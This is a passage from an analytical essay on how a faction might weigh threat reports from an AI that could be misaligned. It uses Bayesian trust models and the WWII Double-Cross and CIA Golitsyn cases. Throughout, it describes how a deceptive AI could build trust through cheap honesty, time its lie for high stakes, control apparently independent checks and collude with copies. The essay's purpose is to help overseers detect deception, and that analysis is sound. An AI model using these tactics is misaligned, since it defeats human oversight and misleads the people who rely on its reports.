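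The informer says nothing about the AI, but his answer should still change the estimate of its honesty. After the alarm, the threat is probably real if the AI is honest (0.69), but no likelier than it was at the start if the AI is misaligned (0.20). Evidence of a threat is therefore also evidence of honesty. A faction can easily lose this connection if it records only the overall probabilities of a threat (0.39) and of honesty (0.38) and treats them as unrelated. It will then use the informer's answer to update the first but not the second.

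Even proof of the threat, instead of an informer's word, would raise the faction's trust in the AI only to 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 it started from. A misaligned AI that always raises the alarm is also right whenever the rival is dangerous, so a true alarm cannot show that the AI is honest. The circular calculation also leaves this out. It assumes that a misaligned AI would rarely give a correct report, even though the faction knows that this report was an alarm, which such an AI always gives.

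This assumes that the informer's letters reach the faction without passing through the AI. If the AI translates them, and a misaligned AI would turn every denial into a confirmation, then a confirmation leaves the threat estimate at 0.39. It also lowers trust in the AI from 0.38 to 0.27, because a misaligned AI's translation would always confirm the alarm, while an honest translation sometimes wouldn't. A faction that mistook the letter for an independent check would raise its threat estimate to 0.72 and hand over control.

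### What would a misaligned AI want the faction to believe?

The example's conclusion depends most on the assumption that a misaligned AI always raises the alarm. Such an AI might instead understate the threat to keep the faction from fighting, because a war could destroy the data centres that run it.

Suppose instead that a misaligned AI always reports that there is no grave threat, with the other numbers unchanged. If the AI gives a reassuring report, taking it at face value lowers the threat estimate from 0.20 to 0.03. The correct estimate is 0.09, three times as high, because the report might come from a misaligned AI that would say the same if the threat were grave. Trust falls a little, from 0.70 to 0.63. If the AI raised the alarm, the faction could be certain that it was honest. Taking the alarm at face value, which was badly wrong in the original example, would then give the correct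 threat estimate of 0.69.

A faction will often not know whether a misaligned AI would tend to raise alarm or to reassure. If it considers the two equally likely, an alarm should bring the threat estimate to 0.47 and the trust estimate to 0.55. The danger from the rival (0.47) is then nearly equal to the danger from the AI (0.45), whereas the original assumption gave a clear answer. The faction has to form some view of what a misaligned AI would want, which general scepticism doesn't provide.

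How unusual the alarm is also matters. Suppose the AI sends a very specific and dramatic warning, which an honest AI would send 9 per cent of the time if the threat were real and 1 per cent of the time if it weren't. The ratio is still nine to one, so someone who trusted the AI completely would again estimate the threat at 0.69. But if a misaligned AI would always send this warning, the threat estimate should rise only to 0.23, and trust in the AI should fall to 0.06. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) identifies this sensitivity to rarity as the behavioural mark of partial trust. Making a signal rarer by the same proportion in every circumstance doesn't affect the conclusions of someone who fully trusts the source, but it can give someone with doubts more reason to distrust it.

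### Two models of an unreliable source

Philosophers have built general versions of this calculation. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best known, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and by Erik Olsson (2011). In both, a person who hears a claim revises her belief in the claim and her trust in the source together. The two models differ in how an unreliable source behaves.

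In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. A number *a* gives the probability that a randomiser will assert the claim. Write *t* for the probability of the claim before the report and *r* for the probability that the source is reliable. After the source asserts the claim:

P(claim is true) = t × (r + (1 − r) × a) / (t × r + (1 − r) × a)

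P(source is reliable) = t × r / (t × r + (1 − r) × a)

A misaligned AI that always raises the alarm is a randomiser with *a* = 1. With the example's starting figures, the formulas give a threat estimate of 0.45 and a trust estimate of 0.32. These differ from 0.39 and 0.38 only because a reliable source in this model never makes a mistake.

The second formula implies that an assertion raises trust only if *t* is greater than *a*. Bovens and Hartmann normally set *a* at 0.5, as do Merdes and colleagues. At that value, a source gains trust by asserting what its listener already considers more likely than not. At *a* = 1, no alarm can raise trust, however sure the faction is of the threat. A faction that assumed *a* = 0.5 for an AI that in fact always raised the alarm would trust it more for repeating what the faction already feared.

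The model also predicts that trust can follow a U-shaped path when a source asserts something unlikely. In the example, trust falls from 0.70 to 0.38, then rises to 0.54 once the informer confirms the alarm. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model on people's judgments of sources and found support for it.

The Bovens-Hartmann model sets a harsh standard because a reliable source must be perfectly reliable. If a source answers yes, then no, then yes to the same question, it is certainly unreliable under the model, and belief in the claim returns to its starting level. The same would happen with an honest analyst who changed his mind twice as new photographs came in.

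Olsson's model allows for partial reliability. The listener spreads her probability over every level of reliability *x*, from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (no better than chance) to 0 (always wrong). Merdes and colleagues call a source below 0.5 anti-reliable. If *m* is the average of these levels, weighted by their probabilities, an assertion changes belief in the claim to:

P(claim is true) = m × t / (m × t + (1 − m) × (1 − t))

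The listener then multiplies the weight on each level of reliability by x × t + (1 − x) × (1 − t) and rescales the results. This shifts weight to the higher levels if she already leaned towards the claim, and to the lower levels if she leaned against it.

When *m* is below 0.5, the listener takes an assertion as evidence for its opposite. People sometimes reason this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked people how convincing they found various claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, then asked again after attributing each claim to a particular person. For unreliable sources, such as a drug addict, the average rating fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 1.7 points in a second experiment.

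Applying this to the faction's AI could be a serious error. The misaligned AI in the example always reports a threat, like a stuck alarm, so it is right whenever the threat is real. A faction certain that it had such an AI should leave its threat estimate at 0.20 when the AI reports a threat. If it instead treated the AI as a liar, with an *m* of 0.3, it would lower the estimate to 0.10 and feel safer even when the AI was warning of a real attack.

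### When trust comes from agreement

There are two ways to learn how reliable a source is. *Outcome-based* updating compares its statements with what turned out to be true, as doctors can do with a pregnancy test. *Expectation-based* updating compares them with what the listener currently believes. We all do the second to some extent. If a stranger tells you that the earth is flat, you will trust him less as a source without first checking the claim.

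Olsson's equations show how this can go wrong. Suppose a listener starts undecided about a claim, at 0.50, with a mild trust of 0.67 in the source, spread over the levels of reliability as in Merdes and colleagues. The source asserts the claim three times. If she updates after each report, her belief rises to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.90. Her trust stays at 0.67 after the first report, because she had no opinion for it to agree with, and then rises to 0.70 and 0.75. Her trust rises without evidence from anyone else, because the later reports agree with a belief that the first one produced. Her belief and trust would have risen by the same amounts if the source had been lying every time.

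Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how much this matters. In each run, a source sent ten reports about one claim, and each report was true with a fixed probability. They paired 21 levels of source reliability, from always wrong to always right, with 21 base rates (how often the claim was true across runs), and ran each combination 1,000 times. They compared Olsson's listener and a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's with one whose trust stayed at 0.66 and one who knew the source's true reliability.

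When the listeners started undecided about the claim, the two who updated their trust were about as inaccurate as the one who never did, and neither identified a consistent liar. Olsson's listener can represent a liar in principle, but if she starts with a little trust, a consistent liar looks to her like a consistent truth-teller. Starting with neither trust nor distrust doesn't solve the problem, because at an *m* of 0.5 she ignores the source and learns nothing.

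Results improved when the listeners knew the true base rate beforehand. Olsson's listener then did noticeably better against anti-reliable sources, although she still made large errors. When the base rate was extreme, she relied on it so heavily that she almost ignored the reports. As a result, she did worse than a listener with fixed trust when the sources were very reliable. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, similarly concludes that the strategy can beat a fixed guess about reliability only when the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough.

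The faction's difficulty is that its background knowledge may come from the AI. If the AI wrote last month's assessment, an analyst who finds this week's warning plausible because it fits that assessment is relying on the AI twice. The listener in the simulations also has an easier task than the faction, because the simulated sources have no aims and don't choose when to mislead.

Part of the trouble comes from updating one report at a time. A listener who calculates correctly keeps the whole table of possibilities, or goes back to the original estimates and considers all the reports together, so their order makes no difference. In the example, if the informer had spoken first, he would have raised the threat estimate from 0.20 to 0.50, and the AI's alarm would then have raised it to 0.72, the same final figure. If the listener carries forward only her latest belief and her latest trust,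 she loses the connection between them, and the order of the reports starts to matter. Merdes and colleagues doubt that returning to the original estimates fully solves the problem, because the listener then uses her original trust estimate to interpret every report, however many arrive. They conclude that neither approach is a satisfactory way to learn reliability without outcomes to check against.

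In a group, the errors can reinforce one another. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated networks of 50 people who received evidence that was right about two-thirds of the time and passed on their opinions. Those who updated their trust moved towards the truth faster at first, but people with fixed trust later overtook them. Some networks of updaters split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, though no one in the simulation had a motive for taking sides. The split occurred because people who had come to distrust a source took what it told them as support for their own side. A faction whose military staff trusts the AI and whose safety staff doesn't might divide in the same way, as each new report strengthens both groups' views.

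People judge a source partly by whether its claims match what they already believe. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate a source's reliability before and after reading one of his claims. Expected claims raised the rating by about half a point out of ten, and unexpected claims lowered it by about one point. In a replication with 79 people, expected claims again raised the rating by half a point, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive. If officials respond like these participants, an AI could gain their trust without saying anything false, by telling them what they already think about the rival.

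Outcomes are a better basis for judging an adviser when they are available. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learned to rely less on an AI adviser that was always wrong only if the experimenters told them the right answer after each conversation. A faction rarely learns whether a threat estimate was right. If it arms itself and the rival doesn't attack, the warning may have been false, or the preparations may have deterred the attack.

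### Which reports are still worth something?

A report from a distrusted source is still useful to the extent that honest and dishonest sources would send it at different rates, or that even a dishonest source would have reason to be accurate.

A misaligned AI risks exposure if it invents a claim the faction can check. So if the AI reports 40 tanks at a railway junction and the faction can send an aircraft to look, the faction can give the count some credence even before the aircraft returns. The faction needs to keep control of the aircraft, and to choose which claims to check in a way the AI can't predict. Otherwise the AI can be accurate only about the claims it expects to be checked.

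In *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, Hu and Ho model a listener who tries to learn the truth while also working out a source's expertise and intentions. They reach the related conclusion that the listener has to anchor its judgment of the source in some knowledge the two already share. For the faction, this means maintaining knowledge of some subjects independently of the AI and asking the AI about them from time to time.

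A correct answer to a checkable question is much weaker evidence of the AI's loyalty. If an honest AI and a misaligned one would each get the tank count right 95 per cent of the time, a correct count should not change the estimate of the AI's trustworthiness. A wrong count is evidence about loyalty only if one kind of AI makes such errors more often, and a careful deceiver might make fewer of them than an honest AI with poor photographs.

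Statements against the source's interest are useful because honest and misaligned AIs should make them at different rates. In the original example, a misaligned AI always wants the faction to be afraid, so only an honest AI could report that there is no grave threat. That report would move trust in the AI to 1 and the threat estimate to 0.03.

No faction should go that far, because a misaligned AI that knew about this rule would sometimes send a reassuring report to earn trust. If it did so half the time, whatever the truth about the rival, a reassuring report would raise trust only from 0.70 to 0.78. An honest AI in the example sends a reassuring report 74 per cent of the time, and if a misaligned one did so equally often, the report would not affect the trust estimate. The faction would still gain something, because the AI would have to give up some alarms to deceive it. But the AI can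 send reassuring reports when little is at stake and save its false alarm for when the stakes are high.

The faction also has to know the AI's interest. If a misaligned AI fears war, it has a reason to give reassuring reports, so an alarming report goes against its interest. A faction would have misjudged that interest if it had read Agent-5's peace proposal in *AI 2027* as a concession because the proposal contradicted the earlier warnings.

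A concession is more convincing if the faction can see that the AI gave something up by making it. If an AI reports a flaw in the system confining it, and engineers confirm and repair the flaw, the AI has lost a possible way out. Merely admitting that it might be biased takes nothing away from the AI, and may earn it a reputation for candour. Even the repaired flaw isn't conclusive, because the AI might have known of two flaws and reported only one. A long record of true reports and self-damaging admissions wouldn't be conclusive either, because the AI might be telling the truth only until the stakes are high enough.

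## German intelligence and the British double agents, 1940 to 1945

British intelligence used this sort of strategic honesty for years during the Second World War. Under British direction, agents whom Germany believed it had planted in Britain sent back a lot of true information so that German commanders would believe some false information in the summer of 1944. Each agent was a *controlled source*, someone who appears to serve one side while the other side directs what he reports. The Germans mostly trusted these agents, whereas the faction already doubts its AI. But the Germans relied on them for the same two judgments. They used the agents' reports to judge what the Allies were planning, and they judged the agents by how accurate those reports seemed.

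### How Britain came to run Germany's spies

The network began with Arthur Owens, a Welsh-born electrical engineer whom the British codenamed Snow. Tavares (2001) writes in *Operation Fortitude* that Owens offered his services to MI5, the British Security Service, in 1938, but Andrew writes in *MI5 in World War II* that MI5 discovered he was spying for Germany and turned him soon after war broke out. In either case, the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, came to trust Owens. It gave him a radio transmitter and told agents who arrived later to contact him, and he passed them on to MI5. According to Tavares, the Abwehr sent 21 agents ahead of its planned invasion of Britain. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself.

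Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claimed that MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He limited the claim to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the return of British armies there in 1944. Before France fell, Germans could still visit England on business, and one came to sell a patent bandage. After that, the only legitimate routes in ran through Sweden or Portugal, and MI5 could watch them.

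Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the Twenty Committee, which was named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. It met weekly from January 1941 to May 1945 and decided what the agents could tell Germany. According to Andrew, MI5 turned 120 German agents during the war.

For a long time the British did not believe they had caught every German agent. The Germans had told one recruit, codenamed Hittite, to order late breakfasts at the Regent Palace Hotel in London until a contact approached him, which suggested that another agent was still at large. MI5 therefore vetted every message its double agents sent, on the assumption that unknown German agents might contradict it. By July 1942, according to HistoryNet, the British had concluded from decoded German messages that there were no such agents. Masterman later regretted the caution because it had made them miss chances to deceive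 the Germans.

He wrote his account in 1945 as an internal MI5 report, so he was describing his own department's success. But the decoded messages are good evidence that Berlin received the agents' reports and believed them. German records examined after the war also support his claim about the captures.

### Garbo and his 27 sub-agents

Juan Pujol, the most successful of the double agents, started deceiving Germany before he had any connection with MI5. He was a Spaniard who hated Nazism, and in 1941 he offered three times to spy for Britain but was turned away each time. He then told German intelligence in Madrid that he was a pro-Nazi official about to travel to London. The Germans trained him in secret writing and asked him to build a spy network in Britain. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports from a guidebook, some reference works and a few magazines.

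The reports contained mistakes that anyone who knew Britain would have caught. MI5's *Agent GARBO* quotes his claim that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". He also couldn't add up expenses in pounds, shillings and pence, so he itemised them and promised to send the total later. The Germans noticed neither problem. When he invented a convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, the German U-boat command prepared to intercept it, and British codebreakers read the orders. That convinced MI5 of his value, so it brought him to London in April 1942, gave him the codename Garbo, and assigned him a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris.

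Pujol and Harris invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, a talkative American sergeant and the leader of a group of Welsh fascists. They wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each, before they began sending most of their messages by radio in August 1943. MI5 cites the official history's judgment that the volume of material led the Germans, at least those in Spain, to stop trying to get anyone else into Britain, so they were no longer seeking independent sources there.

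The invented sub-agents also protected Garbo's record. Good reports counted in favour of the whole network, but if one turned out to be false, he could blame a sub-agent and drop him. When a large fleet was about to leave Liverpool, which a competent spy there would have seen, he reported that his Liverpool man had fallen ill. The man then "died", MI5 placed an obituary in a local newspaper, and the Germans paid his widow a pension.

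The true reports needed just as much care. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, a sub-agent on the Clyde reported that a convoy had left port in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was accurate, and the letter containing it was postmarked well before the landings, but the British made sure it arrived too late to use. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent."

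MI5 used the same method on D-Day, 6 June 1944. Garbo had asked his German contacts to listen at three in the morning for an urgent message, which would report that troops in a camp near Southampton had received embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and were about to leave for France. According to Thames & Hudson's *Garbo*, the British had timed the warning so that it would make no military difference. The German operator did not answer until about eight, when the landings had begun and MI5 could add more true details. Garbo complained bitterly of negligence, and the Germans thought even better of him because the fault appeared to be theirs.

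Garbo had built this reputation for the deception he carried out on 9 June. In a very long message, which he asked the Germans to pass to their High Command, he reported on a meeting with his agents. He said that an American army group under General George Patton was still in south-east England, so the Normandy landings were a diversion and the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, the part of the French coast nearest England. The army group was largely imaginary. Two days later a German message to Madrid described the past week's reports from Garbo's network as "confirmed without exception".

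Some of that confirmation was real, but it showed only that the landings had happened. The German officers trusted a claim about intentions, which they could not check in time, because of a record built on facts they could check.

### How much of the German mistake was Garbo's doing?

On 9 June, Garbo reported an order of battle with about 75 Allied divisions in Britain, when there were really about 50. German intelligence was already working with a figure close to 75 before he sent the message, so it cannot have caused the whole error.

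Patton's army group accounted for eleven of the missing divisions, less than half of the gap. The British had also invented a force in Scotland to threaten Norway. They supported these armies with dummy tanks and aircraft, and with false radio traffic for German listening stations to pick up. FAS's *Fortitude South* treats signals deception as a major part of the plan in its own right. A German belief that matched the double agents' reports therefore did not necessarily result from them.

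The Germans were responsible for some of the error themselves. Foreign Armies West, the staff section that estimated Allied strength, tended to overestimate it. There is only thin evidence for the often-repeated story that its officers exaggerated on purpose because they expected their superiors to cut any number they submitted. Tavares also says rivalry among the German intelligence services sometimes made their work useless.

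Hitler had expected an attack around Calais all along, so Garbo did not have to persuade him. That makes it harder to say what Garbo achieved. Agreeing with what Hitler already believed may even have earned Garbo some trust, as the models in the worked example predict.

Garbo's most distinctive contribution was probably to keep the Germans expecting an attack on Calais after the Allies had landed in Normandy. Radio traffic could suggest that an army was in Kent, but someone had to explain why it stayed there while its allies were fighting in Normandy. Garbo's explanation led the Germans to treat the landings as evidence that an attack on Calais was coming, rather than as evidence against it.

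There is some direct evidence that Garbo's reports mattered. According to FAS, Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited them when he met Field Marshal Keitel of the High Command. MI5 says that Rundstedt overruled a proposal by General Rommel to move divisions from Calais to Normandy, and that two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions stayed near Calais through July and August. According to an MI5 report to Churchill four weeks after the landings, which Andrew quotes, the Germans had stopped some divisions on their way to Normandy, or decided not to send them, because of the possible threat to Calais. The report shows that the threat held divisions back, but not how many would have stayed because of the radio traffic and Hitler's expectations alone.

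### Many reports and one controller

A German officer who doubted Garbo could compare his reports with those of other agents, which would normally be a sensible check. But the same British committee supervised all of these agents, and one of its duties was to make sure that comparing their reports would not expose the deception.

Masterman explains that glaring contradictions between two agents' reports would make the Germans distrust one agent or both, so the committee kept the reports reasonably consistent but not too similar. Before D-Day, MI5 gave its agents snippets that fitted together like a jigsaw. A German analyst who put them together would reach the conclusion the British wanted and could reasonably think it was his own.

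Suppose an analyst thinks Calais and Normandy are equally likely landing sites. Each of his agents, if genuine, is right 80 per cent of the time, and genuine agents err independently. There is also a one in ten chance that the British control all of them, in which case they will all report Calais whatever the truth. These numbers are made up. The following table shows what he should believe if every agent reports Calais.

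| Agents, all reporting Calais | Confidence in Calais if he rules out British control | Confidence in Calais if he allows for it | Chance of British control after the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

When agents' reports agree, an analyst who rules out a common controller becomes almost certain they are true after five reports, while one who allows for a controller gains confidence up to the third agent and then starts to lose it. Ten genuine agents who were each wrong a fifth of the time would rarely all agree, so unanimity is a sign of control. The committee's rule against close resemblance between reports hid this sign. A few harmless disagreements would have made the agents look independent, but they would have remained just as useless as checks on one another.

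The Abwehr made the problem worse by giving new agents an existing agent to contact in an emergency. Masterman says this contact was almost always someone MI5 already controlled. The new agent might have been an independent check on the older one, but he lost his independence when he got in touch.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's copies have a hidden channel, which puts them in the same position as these double agents. AI models from different companies may also agree because they share errors, even if no one is directing them.

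### Which checks could have worked?

Masterman counted six main sources of German information about Britain: air reconnaissance, radio interception, prisoners of war, older knowledge updated from newspapers, neutral embassies, and agents. The British claimed to control only the agents. The committee worried about the other sources, especially air reconnaissance, because the Germans would probably abandon an agent if photographs contradicted him. That risk limited what the agents could safely say.

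By 1944 this limit was weak. Aerial photographs and radio interception were independent of the agents, but the British had arranged for both to support the agents' story. Allied fighters kept most German aircraft away from southern England, so photographs were scarce, and the dummy equipment was placed to appear in those the Germans did get. German radio operators intercepted the false traffic. A photograph also could not have shown whether an army in Kent was meant for Calais or for Normandy.

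The Germans had better opportunities to catch Garbo in 1941, when he was in Lisbon and had never seen Britain. An official who knew Glasgow could have exposed him from his letters. MI5 later made its agents harder to detect this way by having them live their cover stories as far as possible. If the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and reported what a nervous spy could have seen. Masterman had learned from interrogations how quickly an invented journey could be exposed. A suspect might describe taking a ferry across a river where the interrogator knew there was a bridge.

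Even without access to Britain, the Abwehr could see how long its agents there kept transmitting. A spy who transmits by radio for years runs a high risk of being located, so his survival needs an explanation. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (full)* criticizes the official histories for barely covering how the Abwehr handled this. A careful or lucky agent might survive without being under enemy control, but survival is more likely if the enemy wants him on the air. The longer an agent lasted, the more the Abwehr should have asked why.

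The Abwehr officers in charge of the agents had reasons not to question them. Any officer could recruit and run an agent, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on the agent's reputation. Masterman found that when Berlin doubted a double agent, the agent's chief defender was always the officer who ran him. That officer knew the most about the case but also had the most to lose by exposing it. The officers also almost always ignored candidates whom the British put in their way, but had a childish faith in people they had discovered themselves.

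Someone outside that chain could have used a simpler test by checking how many of Garbo's accurate reports had arrived in time to hurt the Allies. The Germans had counted the late North African letter and the late D-Day warning in his favour, but both would have looked less impressive beside a record of the harm each accurate report had done to Britain.

### Sobel's model of the patient enemy

Masterman compared running double agents to holding shares in a doubtful gold mine. An investor can sell early for a small profit, but must risk losing everything to make a fortune. He insisted that an agent usually had to report truthfully for a long time before telling the lie. Sobel (1985) modeled this problem mathematically in *A Theory of Credibility*.

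In his model, an informant knows a fact that the listener needs. The informant may be a friend, who wants the listener to do well, or an enemy, who wants him to do badly, and the listener doesn't know which. They meet repeatedly, with different stakes each time. After each meeting the listener finds out whether the report was true and revises his trust. A friend is always honest. An enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, so that he stays credible, and lies when the immediate gain outweighs what he could still gain later from being trusted.

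A version with two questions shows where that point comes. The listener begins with a trust of 0.70. The stake is 1 on the first question and 10 on the second. For each question, he divides his forces between two places according to his confidence in the report. He loses the stake times the square of the share he sends to the wrong place, and an enemy gains whatever he loses.

Suppose that the enemy first tells the truth on the small question and then lies on the large one. The listener expects the truth on the small question from either kind of informant, so he follows the report completely and loses nothing. On the large question he follows the report only as far as he trusts the informant, so he sends 70 per cent of his forces to the wrong place and the enemy gains 10 × 0.7² = 4.9.

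If the enemy lies the first time instead, he gains 1 × 1² = 1, but the listener then knows he is an enemy. On the large question the listener ignores him and divides his forces equally, which gives the enemy 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. His total is 3.5, so he gains more by being honest on the small question. Lying at once becomes tempting when the first stake exceeds 2.4, because 2.4 + 2.5 = 4.9.

In this example, the listener's trust stays at 0.70 after the first true answer, because an enemy would have told the truth too. If the first stake rises to 5, an enemy would lie to a listener who expected the truth. But if the listener expected every enemy to lie, an enemy could win his complete trust by telling the truth. The enemy therefore has to be unpredictable, and with these numbers he lies about 40 per cent of the time. A true answer then raises the listener's trust to 0.79, since some enemies would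 have lied.

According to Sobel's abstract, an informant becomes credible by consistently providing information that is "accurate and valuable". Garbo's late warnings were accurate but had almost no value by the time they arrived. A British controller would have been as willing as a genuine spy to send them, so they should hardly have affected German trust.

Trust also increases the gain from betrayal. If the listener in the example trusted the informant at 0.90, a lie on the large question would be worth 8.1 instead of 4.9. In *Trusting a Double Agent*, Grant (2021) models an agent who deals with two opposing intelligence organisations. Grant finds that the more one organisation trusts the agent, the more inclined he is to side against it. This is because he can gain the advantage he wants only at the expense of someone who trusts him.

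Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, find similar patience in a spy who can secretly read an opponent's messages. The spy may wait several rounds before acting on them. With each quiet round, the target becomes less suspicious and writes more openly, which makes the information more tempting to use. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that nobody is reading the messages. The British were reading German messages, and the Twenty Committee learned from them which of its stories Berlin believed. Like the informant in Sobel's model, the British had to earn trust, but they could also check how much they had.

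An enemy in Sobel's position also has to forgo small, immediate gains. Masterman thought that any naval officer would want to sacrifice an agent at once to save a ship or sink a submarine, so he wanted MI5, which had no fleet or army of its own, to run the agents. A patient enough AI could forgo such gains without a committee to restrain it.

Sobel's model fits Garbo less well after the betrayal. In the model, the listener discovers the lie and the informant loses all credibility. But on 29 July, seven weeks after Garbo's message about Calais, the Germans told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. His claim had set no deadline for the attack, so each week without a second landing was compatible with an attack the following week. If the attack never came, the Allies might have dropped the plan.

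This matters for threat estimates, which are often just as hard to refute. If the listener in the example could never discover that the first answer was false, the enemy would lose nothing by lying on both questions and would have no reason to be honest at first. A faction might be watching for its AI to betray it after building up a record of honesty, when the AI had been misleading it about the rival from the beginning.

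### Does a double agent always get caught?

*Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) offers a more hopeful answer. It models a mole whom two rival agencies have each coerced into serving them. He survives only while both agencies hold beliefs that make him worth keeping. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia call this region of beliefs the corridor of survival, and they prove that the arrangement can exist in equilibrium but must eventually collapse.

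The deception breaks down for three reasons. First, the mole's level of effort and the traces he leaves reveal something about him, so the agency he is deceiving keeps learning. Second, the game has a last period, when nobody has a future to protect, so cooperation starts to unravel before then. Third, each period carries some risk that he won't survive it, and that risk accumulates. The first reason is the most interesting because the deception itself produces the evidence that ends it.

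Garbo's case doesn't fit several of these assumptions. He was a volunteer, so MI5 did not have to fear that German threats would pull him back. Most of the agents in his network were imaginary, so they could not confess. The Abwehr received plenty of evidence about him, but the British chose most of it, and German officers interpreted it in his favour. In September 1944, MI5 feared that the Germans were about to discover him and had him go into hiding, but false reports from his network continued.

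Even where the result holds, temporary credibility may be enough. A double agent with a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month has a 16 per cent chance of lasting three years. At 1 per cent a month, the chance is 70 per cent. Exposure is certain in the end at either rate, but Britain only needed Garbo's credibility to last until Normandy was secure. Similarly, an AI would not need both sides to keep employing it if it could gain enough control before the faction learned what it was.

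The result also depends on the deceived agency learning the right lesson, which suspicion alone does not ensure. Anthony Blunt, a Soviet agent inside MI5 from June 1940, sent Moscow so much intelligence that it seemed too good to be true. In 1943, as Andrew recounts, Soviet intelligence concluded that Blunt and the other four members of his Cambridge spy ring were part of a British double cross. Soviet intelligence did not accept that all five were genuine until a few months before D-Day.

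## Golitsyn and the CIA, 1961 to 1975

In the 1960s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) came to suspect that Soviet defectors were part of a plot, much as Soviet intelligence had suspected its best British spies. Its doubts rested largely on the word of an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, who left the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, on 15 December 1961. He told the Americans that the KGB was running an enormous programme of deception against the West, had a spy high inside the CIA, and would send false defectors to discredit him. The CIA therefore relied on Golitsyn both to describe what the KGB was doing and to tell it which later informants to believe.

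James Angleton, who ran the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff for more than twenty years, adopted Golitsyn's view. Colleagues who rejected it called it the "Monster Plot". John Hart, a retired officer, kept that name when the agency brought him back in 1976 to re-examine the affair. His findings survive in two CIA versions, *Counterintelligence in the Case of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (1976) and *The Monster Plot*. Hart harshly criticized the theory, and everyone on his team had worked for the part of the CIA they were judging.

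### How contradicting Golitsyn confirmed him

Suppose a second defector arrives and says that he knows of no grand deception and no spy high in the CIA. Golitsyn predicted that such a man would come, so an officer who believes Golitsyn concludes that the newcomer is a false defector and that Golitsyn was right. If a third defector vouches for the second, the officer concludes that the third is false too.

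Golitsyn's warning was reasonable in itself. If the KGB was deceiving the West on that scale, it had good reason to discredit the man who had exposed it. But if Golitsyn was mistaken, genuine defectors would contradict him too, just by telling the truth. If a contradiction is about equally likely either way, it should not change the officer's confidence in Golitsyn.

Probability theory requires an officer's current confidence to equal the average of what it would be after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely he thinks that news is. An officer might be 60 per cent confident in Golitsyn and think the next defector is equally likely to agree with Golitsyn or contradict him. If a contradiction would raise the officer's confidence to 70 per cent, agreement would have to lower it to 50. If a contradiction wouldn't lower his confidence in Golitsyn, agreement can't raise it.

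Intelligence officers normally judge a report by whether independent sources confirm it. Hart's CIA study explains how the Monster Plot removed that check. If any defector might be working for the KGB's grand design, "there were by definition no longer any valid independent sources", because anything he said could be part of the deception. Unlike Roxanne, who had only one fuel gauge, the CIA had other sources, but it dismissed them because Golitsyn had warned that they would be unreliable.

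The CIA's officers had some grounds for their suspicion. The KGB had already placed Kim Philby and George Blake in British intelligence and Heinz Felfe in West Germany's. Felfe had become deputy head of West German counterintelligence against the Soviets, and some CIA specialists believed that the Soviets had helped him rise by letting him uncover real Soviet operations. Hart's CIA study found that this theory had enough substance to explain its strong effect on them. After Felfe, it was plausible that the KGB would sacrifice true secrets to make a false source credible.

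Golitsyn had also given the CIA facts that it could verify. Early in 1962 he was diagnosed as a "paranoid personality", but according to Hart, officers worried only that he might break off the debriefing and did not think less of what he told them. They apparently thought that if they kept him stable, they could rely on his sweeping theories as well as his facts. German officers had made the same inference about Garbo.

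### Who could examine Golitsyn?

Angleton obtained exclusive control over Golitsyn and decided who in the CIA could see Golitsyn's information. David Murphy, who from 1963 to 1968 headed the division responsible for operations against the Soviet Union, was allowed to meet Golitsyn only once and saw little of the raw material. Angleton's staff had full access to what the division learned from its own defector, Yuri Nosenko. According to Hart's CIA study, the staff shared its conclusions freely but mostly without supporting evidence.

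Angleton's staff had no Russian linguist for either case. It relied on translations of Nosenko's statements and talked to Golitsyn in English, which he did not speak fluently. Angleton preferred to brief people in person, and his staff never wrote a complete report on the danger it claimed to have uncovered, so nobody outside the staff could evaluate the whole argument. *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009) quotes a colleague who compared Angleton to the Delphic oracle and said that officers seldom claimed to understand his pronouncements, which were "accepted on faith anyway".

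This secrecy did as much as Golitsyn's warning to leave the CIA relying on his own word about whether to trust him. Golitsyn could tell the CIA to distrust later defectors, but only Angleton could stop Murphy's division from studying Golitsyn's record, and he did so with permission from his superior, Richard Helms.

### Nosenko's 1,277 days

Nosenko, a KGB officer assigned to watch the Soviet delegation at a disarmament conference in Geneva, approached the Americans there in June 1962. Tennent Bagley, the CIA officer who met him, believed him at first. Bagley changed his mind back at headquarters, after he read Golitsyn's file and saw how much of Nosenko's information overlapped with it.

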